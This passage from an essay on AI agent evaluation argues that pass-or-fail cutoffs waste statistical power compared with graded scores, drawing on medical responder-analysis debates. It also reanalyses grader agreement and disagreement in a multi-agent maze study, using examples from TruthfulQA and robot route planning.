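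Some researchers justified such splits by arguing that their scales were too crude for finer grades to mean much. Cohen calls this a misconception, since the split adds a new error to whatever error the scale already had. The same is true of a noisy grader. Noise is a good reason to improve the grader or collect more runs, but a cutoff doesn't remove it. The cutoff turns a small error near it into a full-point error and hides errors elsewhere.

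Medical researchers have argued at length about the practice, because many clinical trials count a patient as a "responder" if some measurement improves by enough, and then compare the shares of responders. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculate the number of patients needed for 90% power when a treatment moves the average by a fifth of a standard deviation. Comparing means takes 526 patients per group. Comparing responders takes 827 if the cutoff is halfway between the two means, 1,204 if it is one standard deviation above that point, and 4,053 if it is two standard deviations above, where the responder rates are 2.9% and 1.8%. The sample sizes are within about 1% of what the efficiency formula predicts.

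Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare splitting a variable at the median to discarding a third of the data. They write mainly about variables that predict an outcome. In their example, a model of how patients with a liver disease would fare, keeping a blood measurement continuous explained 31% more of the variability than splitting it at the median. That loss was somewhat smaller than theory would suggest, but still large. They add that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, so an evaluator who dislikes fine numerical scores could use a few grades instead of pass or fail.

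They also warn against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value. The result is often spuriously significant, and it exaggerates the difference. Graded scores make this tempting because scores from 0 to 1 don't determine whether success should start at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

#### A test on language models

To measure the effect of a cutoff on real scores, Kübler and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 8B with two compressed versions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each answer by how closely its wording matched the most similar of several correct answers. They tested the drop in score after compression in three ways: with the full scores, with a cutoff of 0.5, and by counting only which model scored higher on each question.

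| Version | Mean score | p, full scores | p, cutoff of 0.5 | p, which model scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2% | | | |
| Stronger compression | 55.3% | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Milder compression | 58.2% | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

The first p-value is the smallest that 100,000 shuffles can produce, so the evidence from the full scores may be stronger still. After the cutoff is applied, the difference between the models is barely significant for both versions, and only because the tests are one-sided. Two-sided tests, which check for a difference in either direction, would give p-values of about 0.08 and 0.09. An evaluator who used them with the cutoff would have reported no significant difference for either version, even though the full scores would have left little doubt that the models differed on both.

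The cutoff also made the two versions look alike. The stronger compression lowered the mean score by four points and the milder compression lowered it by one, but their p-values are almost equal once the cutoff is applied.

The last column keeps more information than the cutoff, but it treats a large drop on a question the same as a tiny one. This made little difference for the milder compression but raised the p-value for the stronger one from 0.00001 to 0.023, which suggests that much of the damage came from large drops on some questions.

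This is good evidence about power, but it isn't quite a fair test of pass-or-fail scoring. A cutoff of 0.5 on word overlap doesn't correspond to a truthful answer, so the binary outcome lost information without gaining a clearer meaning. The full scores have a similar weakness, because an equally true answer can score lower if it is worded differently. A very small p-value therefore shows that the answers changed in a consistent direction, but not necessarily that they became less truthful.

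### Twenty successes out of twenty

The two success rates in the Fisher example come from *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), in which language-model agents planned routes for nine robots sharing a floor. In one setup, three agents controlled three robots each, and a coordinator checked their proposals. In another, a single agent controlled all nine. The graded measure is a loss, so lower is better. It is the sum of a delivery loss and a large penalty for each collision, and the best possible plan has a loss of 144. A run reached the target if its plan had no collisions and a loss of at most 153.

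On the first map, each setup had 20 runs. The team's average final loss was 149.9 and the single agent's was 156.0, a significant difference (p < 0.001 by a permutation test). The team reached the target in all 20 runs and the single agent in 16, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.11). Under a more lenient binary criterion, ending with a collision-free plan, there is no difference, because all 40 runs succeeded.

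On the binary measure, the team had no failures and the single agent had four. This is the most uneven split possible with four failures among 40 runs, but it still gives a p-value of 0.11. A fifth failure by the single agent would have lowered the p-value to 0.047.

The single agent's four failures ended at 157, 160, 180 and 191. Fisher's test treats them all the same, although the best missed the target by 4 and the worst by 38. It also ignores differences among the successful runs, in which the single agent averaged 152.0, about 2 more than the team. A random shuffle would match the observed difference in loss only if it put nearly all of the poor runs in one group and most of the best runs in the other. The first is fairly likely on its own, but the two together are very unlikely.

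More runs support the idea that the binary test lacked power. On a second map, the team reached the target in 19 of 20 runs and the single agent in 16. Across both maps, the team succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the single agent in 32, and Fisher's test on these pooled results gives a p-value of about 0.03.

The evidence from the graded measure is weaker because each run stopped as soon as it reached the target. The final loss of a successful run therefore depends partly on how far its last improvement overshot the target. The single agent changed one robot's route at a time, whereas a team agent could change three, so the team may have overshot further. This could explain some of the 2-point difference among successful runs, but not the four failures, which account for about 4.4 of the 6.1 points between the averages.

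The second map also shows that one extreme run can keep a difference in average graded scores from being significant. The gap between the average losses was twice as large there, 154.2 against 166.5, but it was not significant (p = 0.26). One of the single agent's runs ended with two collisions and a loss of 353, which made its average much worse and much less certain. The medians, 151 and 155, differed significantly (p = 0.002), because a single bad run barely affects a median.

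The choice of test affects the graded result even on the first map. A t test calculated from the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.02, much larger than the permutation test's. The few poor runs inflate the t test's standard error, while the permutation test uses the actual set of losses.

Ilin and Richtárik then combined both maps as two floors of one building, with 18 robots and a team of six agents. The team reached the target in 19 of 20 runs and the single agent in 9, a significant difference on the binary measure (p = 0.001). Six copies of the single agent working in parallel reached it in 16 runs, which is not significantly different from the team's 19 by Fisher's test (p = 0.34). The difference between the team and the six copies was significant on the graded measure, with the team's median plan 11 above the optimum and the six copies' 15.5 above (p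 ≤ 0.004).

### When pass or fail has more power

The efficiency formula assumes that an improvement shifts every score by the same small amount and that the scores are normally distributed. Agents' scores are often far from normally distributed, with many runs scoring exactly 1, many others scoring 0, and the rest scattered in between.

In the extreme case where every run scores 0 or 1, the graded score is the same as the binary outcome. Applying a cutoff then discards no information, so the formula's loss of 36% or more doesn't occur.

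If some failures earn partial credit, the binary test can even be the more powerful one. Suppose agent B succeeds slightly more often than agent A, but their failed runs are equally good on average, with scores that have a mean of $f$ and a standard deviation of $s$. Each extra success raises the mean score by $1-f$, and the spread among the failures is pure noise. The variance of a graded score is $R(1-R)(1-f)^2 + (1-R)s^2$. Dividing it by the square of $1-f$, and comparing the result with the binary variance $R(1-R)$, gives the efficiency of the binary test relative to the graded one:

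$$1 + \frac{s^2}{R\,(1-f)^2}$$

This ratio is never less than 1. If 30% of runs succeed and the failures average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.25, it is 1.58, so the graded test needs 158 runs to match 100 binary outcomes. By coincidence, the binary test needs almost the same proportion of extra runs in its best case with normally distributed scores.

Which test has more power depends on what changed. An agent that does everything a little better succeeds more often and also gets further in the runs it fails, so a test on graded scores will usually detect the improvement with fewer runs. If the improvement affects only whether a run finishes, the partial scores of failed runs mostly add noise. For example, fixing a bug that made the agent crash at random points lets more runs finish but leaves the remaining failures looking much as they did before.

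Cohen acknowledges that a split can strengthen a relationship when the data are extremely skewed or follow a step function. He considers such data uncommon in the behavioural and social sciences, and says that modelling the step directly would still be better than a split. Skewed and bunched scores are common in agent evaluations, but modelling the step directly is still better there. An evaluator can analyse the success rate and the scores of the failures separately, as the formula for $\Delta M$ does, without losing information.

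A difference in spread can also favour the binary test. Suppose two agents both have a mean score of 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. If success requires 0.8 and the scores are roughly normal, the less variable agent succeeds in about 2% of its runs and the more variable one in about 16%. The means are equal, so a test on them has no difference to detect, while a test on success rates would detect the difference with a modest number of runs. Snapinn and Jiang describe the same pattern in clinical trials and point out that it is difficult to interpret, because a treatment that leaves the average unchanged but creates more responders has apparently helped some patients and harmed others.

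### The defence of counting responders

Supporters of responder analysis know that it reduces statistical power, but think its benefits justify the loss. Snapinn and Jiang quote their argument from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, which says that a large trial can detect average changes too small to matter to anyone. It may then make more sense to define what change would be important for an individual patient and count the patients who achieve it. An average may also not describe any patient's experience if some get almost complete relief and others get none.

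The same argument applies to agents. A rise in the mean score from 0.61 to 0.62 may be statistically significant over thousands of runs and still be too small for users to notice.

Snapinn and Jiang reply that a test on responders has the same problem. Its null hypothesis is that the two responder rates are equal, so a significant result rules out only a difference of exactly zero. With 20,000 runs per agent, success rates of 50% and 51% differ significantly, but even a strict definition of success doesn't make a difference of one percentage point important. In a real case, the compressed Llama model's pass-or-fail accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.000017.

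Snapinn and Jiang would rather test first whether there is a difference at all, normally on the original scale. The size of the difference in means and the responder rates at several cutoffs can then help researchers judge whether it matters. Researchers can also test directly whether the difference exceeds a minimum they consider important, but Snapinn and Jiang say this is rare, probably because it needs even larger trials.

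Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, criticizes dichotomizing more harshly. He says it requires at least 40% more patients, and describes the phrase "clinical relevance" as "a mantra that is chanted to justify bad habits". He also argues that the word "responder" is misleading. Even if every patient in a trial benefited by the same amount, random measurement error would put some above the threshold and some below, and readers would suppose that the treatment worked only for those above it.

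The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose an agent does work worth 0.75 on every task, and the grader's scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.8, about 31% of the runs count as successes. The agent does equally well on all the tasks, but a reader could easily conclude from this result that it can do about a third of them and not the others.

Senn accepts that some dichotomies are natural, such as whether a patient's infection is cured, but he warns that even these can waste information. In a lung cancer trial, researchers could count the patients alive at a fixed date, but comparing how long patients lived is usually better, since a badly chosen date can hide a real difference. A limit on an agent's turns has a similar effect. If two agents both solve nearly every maze within 50 turns, but one usually needs 15 and the other 45, the success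 rate won't show the difference.

Senn's main example, blood pressure, applies less well to agent evaluations. Doctors care about blood pressure because it predicts strokes and other damage, and the full measurement predicts them better than a label of "high" or "normal". For a task like the refund, the binary outcome is what matters, so lower power is a reason to collect more runs. Senn's objection applies much better to a cutoff of 0.8 on a rubric, where the label has no meaning beyond the score that produced it.

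The dispute continues in medicine. Abugov, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?*, define a treatment's benefit as the difference between the means, and caution that splitting continuous outcomes may not be the best practice. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a paper on trials of Alzheimer's drugs, argues that the exact threshold directly affects the findings and that a single threshold is unlikely to suit every patient. It finds no clear statistical justification for the persistent claim that a meaningful change can be defined only for individuals.

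As a compromise, researchers can also keep the question about responders while using the full measurements. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* illustrates the "augmented binary" method, for trials in which a responder must pass a threshold on a continuous measurement and meet a yes-or-no criterion. Researchers fit a model to both kinds of data and use it to give each patient a weight between 0 and 1, rather than a label of 0 or 1. They then compare the weights between the treatment groups.

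A simpler version for agents would estimate the mean and standard deviation of the graded scores and use them to calculate the share of runs that should reach the cutoff. If the scores are normal and about 10% of runs succeed, this estimate is as precise with 62 runs as a plain count of successes is with 100. The reduction in runs depends entirely on the assumption that scores are normal. When the last step of a task is much harder than the rest, runs pile up just below the cutoff, and a normal curve fitted to their scores will overestimate the success rate.

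## Grader disagreement in the maze study

The two measures can also give different results when researchers compare graders instead of agents. In an appendix to their maze study, Davidson and colleagues had several graders score the same runs and tested how well their verdicts agreed. When gpt-4.1 graded each paired run three times, its pass-or-fail labels varied more on successes than on failures, but its graded scores varied more on failures. Both differences were statistically significant.

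### Regrading the runs

In the main study, gpt-4.1 extracts the agreed moves from each dialogue and records how the agents name cells: whether they count from 0 or 1, which corner they count from, whether the row or the column comes first, and whether they use numbers, letters or directions such as "up". Code then converts the route under many naming schemes, checks each version against the real maze and keeps the most favourable result. When an agent works alone, gpt-4.1 only has to copy the final route from the agent's answer, which is much easier than following a negotiation.

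For the grader tests, Davidson and colleagues sampled runs by outcome. For each model, they aimed for 40 solo runs and 40 runs in which the model worked with a copy of itself, with equal numbers of successes and failures in each group. Some models had too few of one kind. Gpt-5 and o3 had no failed solo runs to sample, and Cohere's command-a supplied only three paired successes. The final samples contain 473 solo runs and 485 paired runs. (The appendix lists 15 models, but its results cover 14. Claude-sonnet-4 is missing.)

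The reference grader, gpt-4.1, had already graded each run once. In one test, it graded every run twice more. In the other, OpenAI's o3 and Google's gemini-2.5-flash each graded every run once. Both tests therefore compare three verdicts per run, including the original one from gpt-4.1.

Sampling runs by outcome provides enough successes and failures to compare, but it makes the overall agreement figures harder to interpret. In the full study, pairs of gemini-2.5-flash-lite succeed in 4% of their runs, but half of their 40 regraded runs are successes. If graders disagree more about successes than about failures, the sample will exaggerate the disagreement about weak models like this one.

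### A majority vote against one grader

The first analysis tests whether the results change if the majority of the three graders decides, instead of the reference grader alone. Davidson and colleagues compared the binary outcomes with McNemar's test. They compared the graded scores with a paired t test, or with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test if the differences were not normally distributed. The Wilcoxon test leaves out runs whose score didn't change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases.

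| Runs | Graders | Change in mean score | Cohen's d | p, graded | p, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Same model | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Solo | Different models | −0.03 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Paired | Same model | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Paired | Different models | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

(A p-value of 0.00 is one below 0.005. A negative change presumably means that the majority scored the runs lower than the reference grader did.)

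The graded effect in the first row is negligible, with a d of 0.05 and a change in the mean that rounds to zero, although the graded p-value of 0.01 seems to conflict sharply with the binary p-value of 1.00. With 473 runs, a t test on an effect this small would give a p-value of about 0.28, so the 0.01 almost certainly comes from the Wilcoxon test. Eight changed scores would be enough for a p-value of 0.008 if they all moved in the same direction, so the result could come from a handful of runs.

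The binary p-value in that row is also uninformative. The published disagreement rates fit just two disputed runs out of 473, meaning runs that the graders didn't all label the same way. With two changed labels, an exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.5, whichever way they changed.

Changing the graders affected the solo scores more. The mean fell by 0.03 (95% interval −0.04 to −0.02), but the success rate had no detectable net change. This could happen if Davidson and colleagues averaged the three graded scores, though the appendix doesn't define a majority for graded scores. For example, if two graders give a run 1 and the third gives it 0, the majority label is a success but the average is 0.67.

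Davidson and colleagues conclude that another grading model would be unlikely to change average solo outcomes significantly. This is reasonable for success rates but less convincing for weighted outcomes, where the interval excludes zero by a clear margin. (The p-value of 0.05 must again come from the Wilcoxon test, since a t test on a d of −0.28 would give a far smaller value.) Still, a shift of 0.03 is small compared with the differences the study set out to measure. For example, GPT-4.1-mini can solve mazes alone but has a mean weighted outcome of only 0.39 with a partner.

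Both measures detect a change in paired runs with different graders. An exact McNemar test needs at least nine reversed labels, all in the same direction, to give a p-value that rounds to 0.00. Davidson and colleagues write that the majority votes align "almost perfectly" with the reference, and nine reversals in 485 runs would fit that description.

A majority vote hides much of the disagreement. The reference grader has one of the three votes, so the other two graders can overrule it only if both reject its label.

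### Disagreement within successes and failures

The second analysis counts every disagreement. Davidson and colleagues split the runs into successes and failures by the reference grader's label, then compared the binary disagreement rates of the two groups with Fisher's exact test. For the graded scores, they calculated the standard deviation of each run's three scores, averaged it within each group, and compared the groups with a t test. They also report the average range, which is the gap between a run's highest and lowest scores. The paired runs gave these results:

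| Graders | Measure | 221 successes | 264 failures | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Binary disagreement rate | 14% | 6% | 0.00 |
| Same model | Average standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Same model | Average range | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| Different models | Binary disagreement rate | 29% | 5% | 0.00 |
| Different models | Average standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Different models | Average range | 0.10 | 0.12 | |

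When gpt-4.1 regrades its own work, it is less consistent about successes than about failures on the binary measure, but the reverse is true on the graded measure. Both differences are statistically significant, so evaluators who tested only one measure would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much graders' scores differ on disputed successes. A run that reaches the goal scores 1, so the scores are identical when all three graders call it a success. The average range of 0.05 therefore comes entirely from the 14% of successes that are disputed, and their average range is about 0.05/0.14 ≈ 0.36. With different graders, it is about 0.34. On an eight-step route, this is like one grader recording that the run reached the goal and another that it stopped nearly three steps short.

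Graders disputed 9% of the solo successes, and the range of scores averaged 0.09 across all solo successes. The lowest score for a disputed success must therefore have averaged close to 0, so at least one grader usually gave almost no credit for a route that the reference grader had found correct.

#### The same grader and different graders

A model that rates the same item several times can make the same mistake each time, so its ratings are not independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this on VerifyBench, a set of classification tasks, and found that ten ratings by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. By the same formula, three ratings would be worth between 1.05 and 1.5 independent ratings. The same-grader test therefore shows how much gpt-4.1's verdicts vary by chance, but it can't reveal mistakes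 that gpt-4.1 makes every time.

Using different models raised the disagreement about successes from 14% to 29% and left the disagreement about failures almost unchanged. The graders disagreed on about 64 successes and 13 failures. If the true disagreement rates were equal and the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur less than once in a billion samples.

Some of the 29% is probably also chance variation. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), in which language models identified the step where an agent's run went wrong, attributes part of the disagreement between models to each model's own inconsistency. O3, one of the maze study's extra graders, gave the same answer three times on only a minority of those runs. But the 15 points left after subtracting 14 from 29 can't be attributed to real differences of opinion, because Davidson and colleagues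 didn't measure how consistent o3 and gemini-2.5-flash each are on the mazes.

Graded scores varied between graders about as much on successes as on failures (0.05 and 0.06, p = 0.20). The appendix gives a Cohen's d of 0.02 for this comparison, but with these sample sizes, a t test with p = 0.20 implies a d of about 0.12, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. The difference isn't significant in either case.

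#### Overall agreement

This pattern is hard to see in the overall agreement figures. For paired runs with the same grader, the ICC is about 0.89 and Fleiss' kappa is about 0.87. With different graders, they are about 0.84 and 0.77. A kappa of 0.77 is compatible with disputes over nearly three in ten successes, though readers may well take it to mean that disputes are rare.

The graders disagreed on about 77 of the 485 runs, or 16%. In each disputed run, one of the three pairs of graders still agrees, so the average agreement between pairs is $1 - \frac{2}{3}(0.16) \approx 0.89$. Agreement expected by chance is about 0.50, since close to half the runs are successes. Kappa is then $(0.89 - 0.50)/0.50 \approx 0.78$, close to the published figure.

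The 16% also depends on the sampling. If the rates of 29% and 5% applied to every model, graders would dispute about 6% of runs by pairs of gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which rarely succeed, and about 25% of runs by pairs of grok-3-mini, which succeed 82% of the time.

#### Solo runs

Graders agree much better on solo runs. With the same grader, the ICC and kappa are both about 0.99. None of the 280 successes was disputed, and about two of the 193 failures were. These were apparently runs by qwen-3-235B, the only model with a kappa below 1. The difference in disagreement between successes and failures is not significant for binary scores (p = 0.17), but it is for graded scores (p = 0.02), which have an average standard deviation of 0.00 for successes and 0.01 for failures.

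With different graders, the ICC is about 0.88 and kappa about 0.91. The graders disputed successes more often than failures (9% versus 3%), as in the paired runs. Their graded scores varied by about the same amount in both groups, with an average standard deviation of 0.04 (p = 0.72).

The binary difference has a p-value of 0.02, which rises to 0.06 after a false discovery rate correction for multiple tests. This correction limits the expected share of significant results that are due to chance. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, and so on, then adjusts the results to keep them in order. The rise from 0.02 to 0.06 is consistent with three or four tests.

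Davidson and colleagues therefore treat the solo difference as not significant. This is a fair use of the correction, but it doesn't show that graders are equally consistent about solo successes and failures. The paired runs show a much stronger difference in the same direction, so the solo difference is quite likely real.

The appendix reports no corrected p-values for the paired results. Correcting across the four p-values in the same-grader test would raise the p-value for the graded contrast between successes and failures from 0.01 to about 0.02, which is still significant. The two measures would therefore still give opposite results after this correction.

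### How consistently graders judge failures

In the different-grader test, all three graders agreed on the labels for about 95% of the failures, but the average range of their graded scores was 0.12 for failures and 0.10 for successes. Davidson and colleagues' statement that "failure cases are judged very consistently" is therefore true of the labels but not of the graded scores, at least in comparison with successes.

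Much of the variation in the failures' scores doesn't affect their labels. With the same grader, 6% of the failures are disputed. Even if each of these had scores of both 0 and 1, they would add only 0.06 to the average range, which is 0.10. Assuming that scores below 0 are rare, at least 0.04 must therefore come from runs that all three readings label as failures but score differently. By the same reasoning, at least 0.07 of the 0.12 average range with different graders comes from such runs.

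The scores of failed runs are still fairly consistent in absolute terms. The highest and lowest scores for a failed run differ by 0.12 on average, slightly less than the 0.125 that one step is worth on an eight-step route. That is precise enough for comparing the averages of many runs. However, graders could have given identical scores to most failures and very different scores to a few.

Graders in other evaluations can disagree more about failures. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a language-model judge passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's scoring failed, but failed only 17 of the 1,153 runs that the benchmark's scoring passed.

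Davidson and colleagues also say that repeated scoring compresses the scores towards the mean. The same-grader test supports this indirectly. A success already has the highest possible score, so regrading can only lower it. Since the overall mean stayed the same, the scores of failures must have risen to compensate. The standard deviations alone can't show this compression, because they measure how much scores vary and not whether they rise or fall.

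### Agreement about individual models

The appendix also reports agreement separately for each model that played the mazes. These are the paired results for seven of the 14:

| Model | Runs | ICC, same grader | Kappa, same grader | ICC, different graders | Kappa, different graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2 | 33 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| grok-3 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| claude-opus-4.1 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
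| o3 | 40 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| gpt-5 | 24 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| gpt-5-nano | 27 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| command-a | 23 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

The kappas that Davidson and colleagues report don't support their description of the effects of individual models as negligible outside gpt-5 and o3. With different graders, gpt-5-nano and command-a both have lower kappas than gpt-5 and o3, and claude-opus-4.1's kappa falls the most between the two tests, from 0.97 to 0.66. The ICCs fit the description better, although grok-3-mini's is 0.69, almost as low as o3's.

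Some of the low figures may reflect only a few disagreements. Command-a's graders agree very well on graded scores (an ICC of 0.94) but only moderately on labels (a kappa of 0.57). Command-a has only three successes in 23 runs, and chance agreement is high when nearly all runs have the same label. Kappa would therefore be 0.57 even if the graders agreed on 21 runs, including one success, and split two to one for failure on the other two.

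The perfect ICC and kappa of 1.00 for GPT-5 and o3 on solo runs can also mislead, because their samples contain only successes. When every run has the same label, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so the formula for kappa becomes 0/0. The published 1.00 must be a convention for "no disagreement".

Davidson and colleagues were partly looking for favouritism, because they worried that an OpenAI grader might be better at extracting routes from the dialogues of OpenAI's models than from those of Google's or xAI's. In their reproducibility statement, they report finding no evidence of unfair bias across models. But ICC and kappa measure whether graders agree, not which models benefit when they disagree. A test for favouritism would need each model's average score under each grader, which the appendix doesn't report.

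The same statement reports no evidence of statistically significant noise in the grading. This is too strong, since the appendix reports a significant difference between the majority and the reference grader on paired runs. The main text's claim that average outcomes vary little between graders is much easier to defend.

### Failures that were really successes

When Davidson and colleagues inspected the gpt-5 runs by hand, they found that the runs labeled as failures were successes. In one of them, the two agents wrote "r1c2" for the cell in row 1, column 2. This is clear to a reader, but the code that converts cell names didn't recognize the notation, so the run counted as a failure.

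Judging from the sample sizes, four of the 264 paired failures belong to gpt-5, too few to affect the main comparison much. If the graders disagreed on all four, removing them would lower the disagreement rate for failures from about 5% to 3.5% and slightly widen the contrast with successes.

These runs matter more for interpreting agreement. If o3 or gemini-2.5-flash rewrote "r1c2" in a form the code accepts, a correct verdict would appear as a disagreement. If all three graders copied the notation unchanged, they would agree on a wrong verdict. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), a re-scoring of one multi-agent system's output, states the general point: "Agreement among LLM judges shows reliability, not validity".

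Another fault of this kind affects claude-sonnet-4, the model missing from the regrading results. Two copies sometimes split up and explored the maze separately, which the rules don't explicitly forbid. The code isn't written to handle two separate routes, so it marks the run as a failure. Every grader's output goes through the same code, so adding graders would not necessarily expose the error. Davidson and colleagues say, partly on the basis of many manual checks, that such cases are rare and are not the reason models do worse in pairs. They don't report how often those checks confirmed the automatic verdict.

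### 485 runs from 14 models

Fisher's test and the t test assume that the 485 paired runs are independent. But up to 40 of the runs come from the same model, and a model that writes confusing dialogues will probably confuse the graders repeatedly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem for benchmark questions that come in groups. The usual standard error is correct if results within a group are uncorrelated. If they are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation, and most real cases are between these extremes.

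*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of runs per group, $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same group, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. The maze sample has about 35 runs per model. If $\rho$ were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 2.7, and the 485 runs would give the same precision as about 180 independent ones.

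With this much dependence between runs, the results with different graders would still be clearly significant. The difference between 29% and 5% would fall from about 7.2 standard errors to about 4.4. With the same grader, the binary contrast, 14% against 6%, would shrink from about 2.9 standard errors to 1.8, and the graded contrast from about 2.9 to 1.7, so neither would be significant at the 0.05 level.

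This calculation is rough and may be too pessimistic. Most models contributed both successes and failures, so if one model's dialogues are harder to grade in general, both disagreement rates rise and the difference between them may hardly change. It would be a more serious problem if that difference varied a lot from model to model, but readers can't check this because the appendix doesn't give the two rates for each model. Nine models supplied 180 of the 221 successes, while 13 models supplied 20 failures each, so the difference between the overall rates partly reflects different mixes of models.

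Davidson and colleagues allow for this kind of dependence when they analyse how agents share their maps and why they disagree. In those analyses, they resample whole pairings of models instead of single runs. The same method would have suited the grader tests, although 14 models is a small sample for it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that tests at the 5% level that use 11 to 20 models as groups produce false positives 8 to 12% of the time.

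## Why graders disagree more about some outcomes than others

In the maze study, different graders disputed 29% of the paired successes but only 5% of the failures. A gap like this can appear even if every grader applies the same rules and makes only occasional random mistakes. Successes may be easier to misread, one label may be rarer than the other, or more of the runs with one outcome may be close to the cutoff.

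### One misread step

A grader has to read every move correctly to recognize a solved maze. Suppose the route has eight steps and the grader has an independent 2% chance of misreading each one. The chance that it reads the whole route correctly is $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so it marks about 15% of true successes as failures.

Graders seldom misread a failure as a success. If a pair of agents stops one step short of the goal in an eight-move task, the grader has to record the missing move by mistake and read the other seven correctly. Even if it makes that mistake 2% of the time and reads each of the other moves correctly 98% of the time, the chance of a false success is only $0.02 \times 0.98^7 \approx 1.7\%$. For a pair that stops two steps short, the chance is about 0.04%.

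The effect on a graded score depends on which step is misread. If the score counts the steps before the first invalid move, misreading the last step lowers a perfect score to 0.875, while misreading the first lowers it to 0. An agent that solves every maze would get a success rate of 85% and a mean score of 0.91.

With three graders, at least one of the other two would dispute $1 - 0.85^2 \approx 28\%$ of the successes that the reference grader recognized. This is close to the 29% in the maze study, but it isn't strong evidence, since some error rate would fit any single figure. The graded scores fit less well. If misreadings were spread evenly along the route, the highest and lowest scores for a disputed success would differ by about 0.6 on average, whereas the maze results imply about 0.35. The misreadings may come later in the route, perhaps because graders sometimes leave off the last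 few moves.

Misreadings may also cluster in a few dialogues. If the grader misreads half the steps in 4% of the dialogues and none in the rest, its average error rate is still 2%, but it marks only about 4% of the successful dialogues as failures.

The direction reverses if the grader tends to credit steps that are missing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu wrote the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge marked 10.4% of the absent elements as present, but only 0.1% of the present elements as absent. In one answer about refrigerators, it credited an expansion valve that the answer never mentions.

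If an answer needs all ten elements to pass and the judge's errors are independent, then at these rates the judge would wrongly fail about 1% of complete answers and wrongly pass about 10% of answers that lack one element. In Zhu's analysis, six of the 180 answers were complete, but the judge gave full marks to nine of the 180.

In the maze study, code checks the extracted route, so an invented move helps only if it happens to be legal and leads towards the goal.

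### The rarer label

Suppose two graders each label 95% of runs correctly, whether the run succeeded or failed, and their errors are independent. If 200 of 2,000 runs are true successes, their labels should look like this:

| | Second grader: success | Second grader: failure |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: success | 185 | 95 |
| First grader: failure | 95 | 1,625 |

The first grader labels 280 runs as successes, but 90 of these labels are wrong (5% of the 1,800 actual failures). The second grader correctly labels most of those 90 runs as failures, which is the main reason it disagrees with 95 of the 280 success labels, or 34%. It also disagrees with 95 of the first grader's failure labels, but there are 1,720 of those, so the rate is only 6%.

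In general, if both graders have an error rate of $e$ and the first labels a share $q$ of the runs as successes, the disagreement rates are

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{q} \text{ for its successes}, \qquad \frac{e(1-e)}{1-q} \text{ for its failures}$$

The number of disputes is the same on both sides, so the smaller group has the higher rate.

Davidson and colleagues sampled equal numbers of successes and failures where they could, but this doesn't remove the effect, because they sorted the runs by the reference grader's verdict. Sampling 100 runs from each row of the table would still give expected disagreement rates of 34% and 6%, because the false successes remain in the first row. Sampling 100 true successes and 100 true failures would give 9.5% for both labels, but that requires knowing the true outcomes.

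When an agent nearly always succeeds, failure labels are less reliable than success labels. If 97% of runs succeed and the grader is wrong 5% of the time, 63% of the runs it labels as failures are actually successes. Pairs of gpt-5 had a 97% success rate, and the sampled runs labeled as failures turned out to be successes, though the one published example was a notation problem rather than a random mistake.

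Separate disagreement rates for each model would help distinguish disagreement caused by a label's rarity from disagreement caused by the difficulty of reading a full route. Rarity alone would lead graders to dispute failures more often than successes for models that succeed more than half the time, whereas misread steps alone would lead them to dispute successes more often for every model.

Kappa also falls when one outcome is rare, as in the earlier example of two graders who agree on 90 of 100 runs. *Autorubric* (2026) gives an extreme case from automatic grading of chemistry answers. For a criterion that 93% of the answers met, kappa was near 0 despite high accuracy.

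### Runs near the cutoff

A small change in a score can reverse a label only if the score is close to the cutoff. Suppose a grader's scores vary around a run's true score with a standard deviation of 0.05, and success requires 0.80:

| True score | Chance that the run passes | Chance that two gradings give different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 27% |
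| 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.60 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

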